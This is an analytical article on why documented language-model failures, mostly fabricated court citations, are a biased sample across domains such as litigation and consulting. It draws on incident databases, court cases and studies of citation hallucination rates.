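# Selection bias in which language model failures get documented, by domain

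## How does a model's error become a documented failure?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is wrong. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false model output presented as fact. The best-known kind is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case, article or book that does not exist. Models also misquote real documents, make arithmetic errors and leave out information the reader needs.

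The public learns about language model errors mostly from court decisions, medical case reports, incident databases and published studies. A documented failure is an error that has entered a record like these, where others can read it. These records are not a random sample of all errors and suffer from selection bias, which means that the recorded errors differ systematically from errors in general. The severity of this bias varies by domain, or field of use, such as litigation, medicine, scientific writing or software.

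Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put his count at 2,334 cases in late November 2026. By comparison, Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) lists one case at each of the four largest consulting and accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), all in published reports. Almost no failures are documented in the internal memos, spreadsheets and market analyses that take up most of the working day in most offices.

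In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 56% of surveyed employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that two thirds of those who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

A domain can have a long record of documented failures because people check carelessly, or because somebody there is always looking for other people's mistakes. So the fact that law has the longest record and consulting the shortest doesn't show that lawyers check model output least and consultants check it most.

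### Three jobs that go by the name of oversight

Talk of "human oversight" of AI tends to run together the work of people who never meet.

Before releasing a model, a developer pays people, called raters, to compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The standard way to use their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that raters prefer. If a rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, the training may reward the wrong one, which could cause errors later.

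Once the model is in use, the first check is the user's, who can read the output before filing it, publishing it or acting on it. For example, a lawyer reviews a draft brief before filing it, and a doctor reviews a drafted note before signing it. An error that gets past this check is an escaped error, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

The output then reaches other people, such as opposing counsel, a judge, a second clinician, a client, or a stranger on the internet. Their review is the later check, and it often happens by accident or because somebody has a motive to look. An audit is more deliberate, because the checker reviews all outputs or a random sample without waiting for anyone to report a problem.

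Any of this work can be weak oversight, meaning oversight by people who cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. But a documented failure is much better evidence about some of these people than about others. If a judge rules that a brief cites six cases nobody can find, the ruling proves that the first check failed or never happened, and that the later check worked. It is almost no evidence about the raters, who did their work long before, on other questions. Learning about them would require comparing the model with one trained by better raters.

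### The route into a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. They mainly have in mind two collections of news reports about AI harm: the AI Incident Database (AIID), which depends on volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The filters also apply reasonably well to a database of court rulings.

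Someone has to notice an error before it can be documented. Fabricated citations are among the easiest errors to notice, because anyone can look up the case and fail to find it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts them at one end of a range, with arguments that quietly hurt the client at the other. Those arguments are harder to notice because there is nothing to look up. Harm that builds slowly is harder still. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, gives the examples of growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single event that a person could report.

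Somebody must then connect the error to AI. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks the same whether a chatbot or an analyst produced it, and an analyst who used a chatbot may prefer not to say so. In the Melbourne survey, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work, according to Euronews (2025). Even when all the facts are available, the link can be uncertain. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that blaming the AI assumes the harm would not have happened without it, and that sometimes nobody can establish this.

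Fabricated citations are also easier to attribute to a model. Courts now treat a plausible-looking but nonexistent case as a sign of chatbot use, and in most of the entries that Charlotin added in spring 2026, the column for the AI tool contains only the word "Implied". This inference produces some false positives. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his 100 British entries mix confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

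Next, the error has to leave a lasting record, but people close chats and overwrite drafts. Paeth and colleagues add that a system's logs may not cover what went wrong, or someone may destroy them, so even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps.

Whoever holds the trace then has to tell an outsider, and the pressures mostly discourage it. Amar Ujala's *रिपोर्ट* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 office workers and IT leaders in ten countries by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. About 31% felt an unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes, and 14% said they had pointed out a mistake and been told to keep it to themselves. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* covers a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 56% had made a major decision based on an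 AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The consequences they named included rework inside the company (just under 40%), delayed decisions (36%) and customer complaints (35%), none of which necessarily leaves a public trace. Companies with something to sell ran both surveys, so the percentages deserve some caution. Pressure to stay silent is still plausible, because few employees gain by publicising an error that they or their firm let through.

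*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI developers keep incident records that outsiders cannot analyse. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that nothing requires the authorities to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, also without public disclosure.

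Even after a failure is reported publicly, whoever runs the database has to notice the report. The AIID had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, of which 4,932 came from just 123 named people. Most of these contributors happened to read an article about an incident and then submitted it. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event within a moving four-day window, so an incident that returns to the news a week later may be entered twice. Both methods depend on what the press chooses to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' own disclosures, lists as its first limitation that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

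The last filter is each database's definition of what to include. The AIID takes in alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played some part. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI led to harm, and files potential dangers separately as hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Both draw on much the same news coverage, yet the OECD's incident total was about six times as large. Charlotin's rule is narrower than either. He includes cases where a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, makes some exceptions at his discretion, and states that he does not track fake citations more broadly. His database would therefore miss a brief that a lawyer withdrew after a private call from the other side, because the court would not have ruled on it.

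The Deloitte case shows how much the documentation of an error can depend on luck. According to Infobae, an academic at the University of Sydney was reading a report that the firm had written for the Australian government and found a citation to a colleague's book. The academic knew the colleague and knew that the book did not exist. Dozens of invented sources were then found, and Deloitte repaid A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee. Much consulting work goes only to the client, and if this report had, the academic would not have read it.

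Mengesha and colleagues use the six filters to rank harms by how likely they are to be documented. Acute, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to English-speaking people who have the means to complain ranks highest. Their examples are a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. In the middle are cases that somebody detects and records but that stall at attribution or disclosure, such as algorithmic bias that surfaces only through a lawsuit. Slow, diffuse harm to people who get little press attention ranks lowest. Their hypothetical example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises the residents of certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified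 the pattern.

This ranking is a reasoned judgment, because measuring it directly would require a complete list of incidents, which the databases lack. But the effect of the filters does multiply, so moderate differences at each step produce a large difference at the end. If 80% of one kind of incident and 50% of another got through each of the six filters, about 26% of the first kind would end up in the database and under 2% of the second, a seventeenfold difference.

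### What a raw count mixes together

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for a rise in the number of records in a domain. People may have become more likely to notice and report incidents. They may be using AI more, which creates more occasions for something to go wrong (epidemiologists call this exposure). Or each use may have become more harmful. Only the last means that the systems, or the people checking them, have got worse.

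Self-driving cars are the clearest real example, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated the distance driven from industry figures, interpolating to fill gaps, and got roughly 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. The mileage estimates would have to be badly wrong for the rate to have risen. They find the same pattern, with weaker data, for chatbots and self-harm.

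Turning a count of errors into a rate requires a denominator, such as miles traveled, that measures how many times an error could have occurred. For language models, this is the number of uses or outputs. Most office uses have no public denominator. For example, nobody knows how many briefs, audit memos or discharge letters people drafted with AI last year.

Counts of failures also depend on what editors treat as a single entry. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular model with even a small chance of hallucinating can mislead thousands of people in much the same way. An editor must then decide whether to record one entry or thousands. Some entries in the AIID represent hundreds of separate harms, while others represent only one.

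Percentages within a database can mislead as much as totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Real harm occurred in 38% of them, but that figure depends heavily on how the events came to light. Responsible disclosures of vulnerabilities and research demonstrations account for 285 records, with real harm in 5. The other 202 are attacks and malfunctions in actual use, with real harm in 179. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations, the percentage would have been lower without agents being any safer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to estimate failure rates from their data.

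### Five numbers behind every record

For errors in documents, the whole chain fits into one line of multiplication:

records = uses × error rate × share passing the first check × share found later × share made public

The first three terms give the number of escaped errors. The product of the last two, the domain's visibility, determines how many of those errors the public can read about.

The first part closely resembles the formula for expected loss in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026): P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. This is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. In the paper's stylised example, a lender processes 1,000 applications a month with a model that fails on 3% of them. With minimal human review, 85% of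 the failures go through, causing 25.5 harmful outcomes a month. With reviewers who catch 85% of the failures, there are 4.5. The model's failure rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the review. The formula does not cover whether anyone outside the lender hears of the harm, which depends on the two further terms.

The table shows the longer formula applied to two domains. Every number in it is invented for illustration, assuming at most one error per document.

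| Invented figures | Litigation | Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 6% |
| Documents with an error | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Share passing the first check | 50% | 80% |
| Escaped errors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Share found later | 40% | 2% |
| Escaped errors found | 400 | 96 |
| Share of those made public | 50% | 5% |
| Records | 200 | about 5 |

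In this example, consultants let through almost five times as many errors as litigators, but the public record contains about forty times as many failures from litigation as from consulting. Ranking the two domains by documented failures would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Differences in visibility reverse the order of the two domains. One in five escaped errors becomes public in litigation, compared with one in a thousand in consulting, a ratio of 200 to 1. Consulting has only 4.8 times as many escaped errors as litigation, so litigation ends up with more documented failures. More generally, the record misranks two domains whenever the one with fewer escaped errors is more visible by a factor larger than the real gap. Real visibility ratios are unknown, and 200 may be too high or too low, but with these escaped errors a ratio of 5 would be enough to reverse the order.

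Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound on harm, since the true total cannot be less than what somebody has already recorded. In the example, at least 200 errors escaped in litigation and at least 5 in consulting, but these minimums don't help to rank the two domains.

### Good later checking makes a domain look bad

A documented failure requires two events that pull in opposite directions. The first check has to fail, and a later check has to succeed.

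A case invented by a language model goes undocumented if the lawyer spots and deletes it, or if the lawyer, opposing counsel and the judge all miss it. An absence of documented failures can therefore mean either that users catch every error or that nobody catches the ones they miss.

If courts and opponents found 80% of escaped errors in litigation instead of 40%, the number of documented failures in the table would double from 200 to 400. Lawyers would be exactly as careful as before, and clients would arguably be better off because more of the errors would be corrected. If later checking stayed at 40% but lawyers improved, so that only a quarter of errors passed the first check, documented failures would fall from 200 to 100.

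The five terms may not be independent. Srivastava and Sah concede a similar problem with their own formula, which assumes that the failure rate does not depend on how far a firm automates, although high automation might discourage testing. In litigation, by contrast, later checking could encourage earlier checking, because a lawyer who expects the other side to look up every citation has a reason to look them up first. Better later checking would then lengthen the record by finding more of the errors that remain, but also shorten it by leaving fewer to find. If the share passing the first check fell from 50% to 25% as the share found later rose from 40% to 80%, the record would stay at 200 even though half as many errors were getting past the first check.

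Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that successful checks do go unrecorded. The catalogue of Kumar and colleagues has 92 records of agents that failed without an attacker provoking them, and 87 of these involved real harm, even though near misses were eligible. It is hard to believe that agents so rarely fail harmlessly, so people probably seldom publish harmless failures. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on cyberattacks against large financial institutions, where 87% of the recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. Their explanation is that these firms must disclose breaches but are likely to handle failed attacks internally.

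The remedy would be a log of errors that people caught in time. Srivastava and Sah argue that separating a model's failure rate from the quality of the checking around it requires either such a log or test data with known error rates. They note that healthcare AI has nothing as standardised as aviation's mature, confidential system for reporting such errors.

### Trends within a domain and comparisons between domains

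A biased record can still show a trend if the bias stays the same from year to year, because it then cancels out. Suppose litigation produces 200 records one year and 100 the next, and one in five escaped errors becomes public in both years. The number of escaped errors has then halved, and we can know this without knowing the share, since the result would be the same if it were one in fifty. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they classify risks as growing or receding instead of estimating their size, provided the method of measurement stays fixed.

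Comparing litigation with consulting is misleading because the two domains have different visibilities, 20% and 0.1% in the example. Dividing litigation's count by consulting's therefore overstates the ratio of actual errors by a factor of 200. Even though each visibility is stable, ten more years of records would only establish the wrong ranking more precisely. The same problem arises between groups within a domain. Most entries in Lee's British collection involve self-represented litigants, people who act in court without a lawyer (pro se, in US usage), and Lee states that the figures do not establish comparative error rates among groups.

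In principle, growth rates can be compared across domains if each domain's bias stays constant over time. In practice, consulting has too few records to show a clear trend. With about 5 records expected a year, the count could range from 1 to 9 by chance alone, so a real doubling of consulting errors could easily be mistaken for random variation.

The condition of constant bias is also hard to meet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, describes how public excitement about AI brings more reports to the AIID, and how each new incident then attracts less coverage as the systems become routine. The two effects partly offset each other, but the proposal suggests that under-reporting probably dominates by a wide margin. If so, the count could fall while harm rises. NASA has run a voluntary reporting system for aviation for decades, yet it states, as Kumar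 and colleagues note, that its reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

So a trend within one domain deserves some trust when we have reason to think that detection and publication have held steady. To compare the level of error between two domains, we need information from outside the record, either an estimate of each domain's visibility or an audit. In the invented example, if auditors drew 1,000 finished documents at random from each domain and found every error in them, they could expect about 10 escaped errors in the litigation sample and 48 in the consulting sample.

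## Why do court filings supply so many of the documented cases?

In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Their client was suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *Mata v. Avianca* was the first widely known case of this kind, and courts have since dealt with more than two thousand others.

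### Charlotin's database

Most counts of these cases are based on one list, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough.

An entry doesn't have to involve a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many of the others end in a warning or an order to explain.

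The collection is crowd-sourced, and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cautions that it is therefore not definitive. A few volunteers contribute many of the cases. In fifty consecutive entries dated between 31 March and 8 April 2026, Charlotin credits an outside contributor for 19, 11 of them from Jesse Schaefer. Charlotin also looks for errors himself. In a January 2026 case, the judge had warned a Kansas plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he had built, which flagged at least two.

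The list grew from 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October and 2,334 by late November. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the 1,345 entries the list held in April 2026. Self-represented litigants were responsible for 803, lawyers for 509 and judges for 16. The judges include one at the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, whose entry lists four invented cases.

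Of the same fifty entries from the spring, 42 involve fabricated material, including invented cases in 40. Other errors often appear alongside the fabrications, with 23 of the fifty entries misrepresenting a real source and 15 containing false quotations. The proportions look similar across the whole list. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counted 933 matters out of 2,203 in which somebody had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

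### How a false citation ends up in a ruling

A US case citation gives the volume and page where a case is printed. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the Federal Reporter, and a reader can look there to see whether the named case appears. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which a model attached this citation to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, when the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. Very few statements in a business memo can be checked so quickly and with so little room for argument.

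The cost of checking whether a cited case exists depends on the country. Canada has a free national database of judgments, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that a simple search is enough to confirm that a case exists. In the United States, the official federal system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single query. Free collections have gaps, so a case missing from one may still be real. CourtListener, a large free archive, returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations that Liu and colleagues used in their tests.

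Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for mistakes, because they can use a fake citation to discredit the whole brief and ask for costs. In one of Charlotin's entries from Alabama, the defendants told the court about the invented cases, and in another from Florida, the defendants asked for sanctions. Outside litigation, a colleague or client usually wants a report to be good and may feel awkward pointing out mistakes.

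Whoever signs a court filing has to answer for it. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer to sign a reply brief in an identity theft case, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked her to explain 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. She first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that this explanation was not credible, fined her $2,500 and listed the suspect quotations, which anyone can now look up.

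People who collect rulings can find such an opinion because legal publishers index it. Castel had attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion in *Mata*. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US law, at first loaded the fake decision's text and added links to the other fake cases it cited, but replaced the text with an image within days. Both now put a warning on rulings that discuss suspected hallucinations, which makes those rulings easy to count. In early June 2026, Lexis had 889 and Westlaw 797, while Charlotin had 1,058 for the United States. The largest count is a third higher than the smallest, even though all three cover the same country's courts.

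All of them miss many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, gives three reasons. Many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges who notice them often don't mention them in a decision, and most US rulings come from state trial courts, which seldom post them where Charlotin could easily search. The effect of the third is clear in his data. About 720 of his 1,058 US cases were federal and about 340 were from state courts, although state courts issue far more decisions. Because federal courts usually publish their rulings, they would supply more of the cases even if hallucinations were much more common in state filings.

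### When the later checks fail

Opposing lawyers don't always check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and didn't check the result. WisBlawg (2025), a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The judges discovered this themselves. They fined him $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, even though they considered the appeal frivolous. Opposing counsel had not alerted them, and apparently learned of the problem only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself.

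Nearly every quotation in the brief was false, and opposing counsel missed it despite having money at stake. The refusal of fees may have changed how other lawyers behave, since those who fail to check now risk losing money. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* draws this lesson from the case. If lawyers have acted on it, some of the cases added since then come from better checking.

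In *Payne v. State* the errors went further. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence in Georgia for murder, asked the trial court for a new trial. Justice Land (2026) writes in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, answered with a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support her argument. The court denied the request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson confronted a prosecutor about the citations when the appeal reached the Georgia Supreme Court. The justices threw out the order, sent the case back, and suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months.

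The case also provides rare evidence of how many errors a careful court can miss. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that the justices first identified nine bad citations, and that Leslie then found 12 more in her own work. The state's highest court had caught 9 of at least 21, or at most 43%. The justices may have stopped looking once they had enough to act on, so this is not a fair test of their ability. Still, the official record of a case can easily include fewer than half of its errors.

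*Noland* and *Payne* are on record because somebody appealed. If Payne had accepted the trial court's order, there might have been no ruling about its citations.

### Solo lawyers, plaintiffs and people without lawyers

To find out which lawyers were filing these briefs, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn took the US entries involving lawyers from Charlotin's list up to early October 2025, removed duplicates and mistakes, and read the rulings behind the remaining 114 (*Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35, and the other 15 fit neither label. The cases involved 129 firms or offices. Half were solo practices, another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers, and two had more than a thousand.

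Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so a large share of the cases would come from them even if every firm were equally careful with AI. To tell whether small firms are more careless, we would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file, and nobody knows that.

If small firms really are overrepresented, they may be making more mistakes. A lawyer who works alone has no junior colleague to check the citations, and Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and thin support staff. They may also use different tools. Of the 34 cases in which a tool was identified, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI products. Demir cites evaluations in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. But no tool was identified in 80 of the 114 cases,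 and Vaquill's later, larger count listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries.

Alternatively, small firms may get caught more often. Many of them sue insurers and large companies, whose lawyers have the subscriptions and staff to look up every case. A large firm that discovers a fake citation in its own brief can correct it quickly and offer to cover the other side's costs, perhaps before a judge has written anything about it. This difference in resources would also help explain why plaintiffs' lawyers appear more often than defendants', since the defence is often better equipped to check citations. This explanation is a guess that the record cannot confirm.

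An audit could help explain why small and large firms differ in the record of documented cases. Researchers would draw briefs at random from the same courts, sort them by firm size and check every citation. If small and large firms had the same share of briefs with fabricated citations, the difference in the record would have to come from how many briefs they file or how often they are found out. If small firms did worse, an anonymous survey of the lawyers could show whether the gap persists among those using the same tool. Researchers could also directly measure how often errors are noticed by counting, for each firm size, how many of the errors they found an opponent or judge had already pointed out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4% of briefs, they would need about 1,100 briefs from each group.

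Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, to clarify how common the problem really is. This would add some of the state rulings that nobody posts online, but it would still count only errors that a court had noticed and punished.

Self-represented litigants are the largest group wherever someone has counted, with about 60% of the US cases and, by Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the British ones. For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched public decisions for phrases that judges use when they cannot find a cited case. He found 111 decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 that flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Self-represented litigants had submitted them in 87 of those decisions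 (78%). Macintosh Zheng is a former litigator who now sells a citation checker, so he benefits if the problem looks serious, but any error in his search would make the count too low. In 54 of the decisions the judge did not identify the specific fake citations, so 211 is a minimum even for the rulings he found.

People without lawyers have more trouble verifying a citation, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent one, so they quite likely let more errors through. They also tend to face opponents who have lawyers, so their filings may get a closer reading than they give their opponents' filings.

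All of these figures concern documents filed with a court or tribunal, which are only part of what lawyers produce. No comparable record exists for contracts, wills or private advice. Contract law is the most common area among Vaquill's US lawyer entries, with 135, but those errors are in briefs about contracts, not in the contracts themselves. A badly drafted clause can't be found by looking up a citation. The other party may notice it but say nothing because it works in their favour, and the client may find out years later or never.

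Even in criminal defence, much of the promising work for AI happens outside the court record. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people working in public defence, who saw the most potential in using AI to go through evidence, such as by transcribing and summarising recordings. If a model's summary of a long police recording left out the one remark that would have helped the defendant, the summary would stay in a confidential file, and nobody would know about the omission unless someone listened to the whole recording.

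### Do more cases mean worse models?

Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. It clearly is for the courts, but the models may have contributed little to the increase.

Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, tested the models directly by giving the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the free version's default model. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. The researchers looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the case name and citation number belonged to different cases.

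The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

A brief contains many citations, so even a low rate of false citations can affect many briefs. If each citation has the same independent chance of being false, a rate of 25% would put at least one false citation in 94% of briefs with ten citations, a rate of 1.23% in 12%, and a rate of 6.57% in 49%. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real figures somewhat lower. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which makes the citations more work to check.

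These results suggest that worsening models are not the main cause of the growth in court cases. The models were at their worst in 2023, when Charlotin's list was nearly empty. The number of US lawyer entries rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.1 arrived too late to account for much of that. The increase from 1.23% to 6.57% may have added to the more recent growth. However, the experiment covers only one company's models, and none from 2026, so it doesn't show how often current models invent cases.

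More people are suing without a lawyer, and a model could have written their filings. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of these cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 16.94% afterwards, and 22.30% in the last quarter of the data. The average number of cases they brought per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number brought by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by about 3%.

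Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, from two categories where the increase was especially large. The method scores features of the writing and sets a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among later complaints written without a court form, the excess over that baseline was 13.9%. The flagged complaints contained markedly more citations than the rest and were more likely to be dismissed (61.1% against 53.6%).

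Cohen-Sasson says explicitly that this design cannot show that AI caused the surge. Whatever the cause, more filings with more citations mean more chances for an error, even if models haven't gotten worse. But self-represented cases rose by only about 55%, far less than Charlotin's list grew. Most of the list's growth must therefore come from a larger share of people using AI, from courts and opponents noticing more errors, or from better collection.

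Collection has clearly improved, and contributors keep adding cases long after a ruling. On 6 April 2026, the Volokh post gave Charlotin's total for 31 March as 17 US decisions. Some weeks later, when the list had reached 1,522 entries, it showed at least 21 for the same day. The worldwide total for past years has also grown. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 at the end of December 2025. By Demir's count in October 2026, 1,264 of the 2,203 matters dated from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years, so contributors had found more than 200 old cases in the meantime.

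The pace at which the list grows has stopped rising, at least for now.

| Date | Entries in Charlotin's list | New entries per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| Late November 2026 | 2,334 | 3 to 4 |

This apparent plateau is weak evidence that errors have levelled off, whether because of better models or more careful lawyers. The table shows when entries were added, which depends on how much time Charlotin and his contributors had. Judges may also have tired of writing about fake citations and started striking them out without comment. The earlier growth was likewise weak evidence that models had got worse.

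The errors may also be getting harder to find. Elrod observed that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are less easy to recognise than an invented case. Because the cases exist, looking up the citation doesn't expose the error, and someone has to read the opinion.

Liu and colleagues tested whether software could do that reading. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 statements, written by language models, of what a case had decided. Their best-performing setup for finding errors used GPT-5 as an agent that could search legal databases and the web. It found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags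 were correct.

Almost all the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. None reliably caught citations to the wrong page of the right case. Even GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Weaker models also missed about half of the altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) found a similar gap with different models and data.

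As courts and law firms adopt such tools, they will catch more of the invented cases, before or after filing. They will more often miss wrong page numbers and distorted rulings. The record of failures could then shrink while clients kept losing arguments because of subtler, undocumented mistakes.

### Law may really have a high error rate

The argument so far has been that litigation makes errors unusually visible. There are also decent reasons to think it may produce unusually many of them.

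Legal writing requires the kind of detail that models tend to invent. A brief needs dozens of correct names, numbers, dates and quotations. Charlotin told The Straits Times that citations always have the same format, so an AI can easily follow the template and produce a fake one. No lawyer knows every past case, so a fake looks as plausible to an expert as to a beginner until one of them looks it up. A doctor reading a drafted note about a patient seen that morning can check it against their memory of the visit.

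People using the models often check the output badly or not at all. In Louisiana in May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. sanctioned a lawyer whose law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations in it that were false or misrepresented the original. Use is also spreading quickly. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

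However, the recorded cases are few compared with the amount of litigation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) called the 719 cases then on Charlotin's list a drop in the ocean. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, plaintiffs have filed about 37,800 federal civil cases per quarter since ChatGPT's release, or roughly 450,000 over the three years from *Mata* to June 2026. Charlotin's list had about 720 federal cases by then, or roughly 1.6 for every thousand filed. The rate is slightly lower without the criminal cases and others that Cohen-Sasson did not count.

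This figure is a lower bound, and it covers cases both with and without AI assistance. If half of the cases involved AI and courts recorded a tenth of the errors, the true rate would be 32 per thousand AI-assisted cases. Other equally reasonable assumptions would give 5 or 100.

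## What do medical reports show, and what do they miss?

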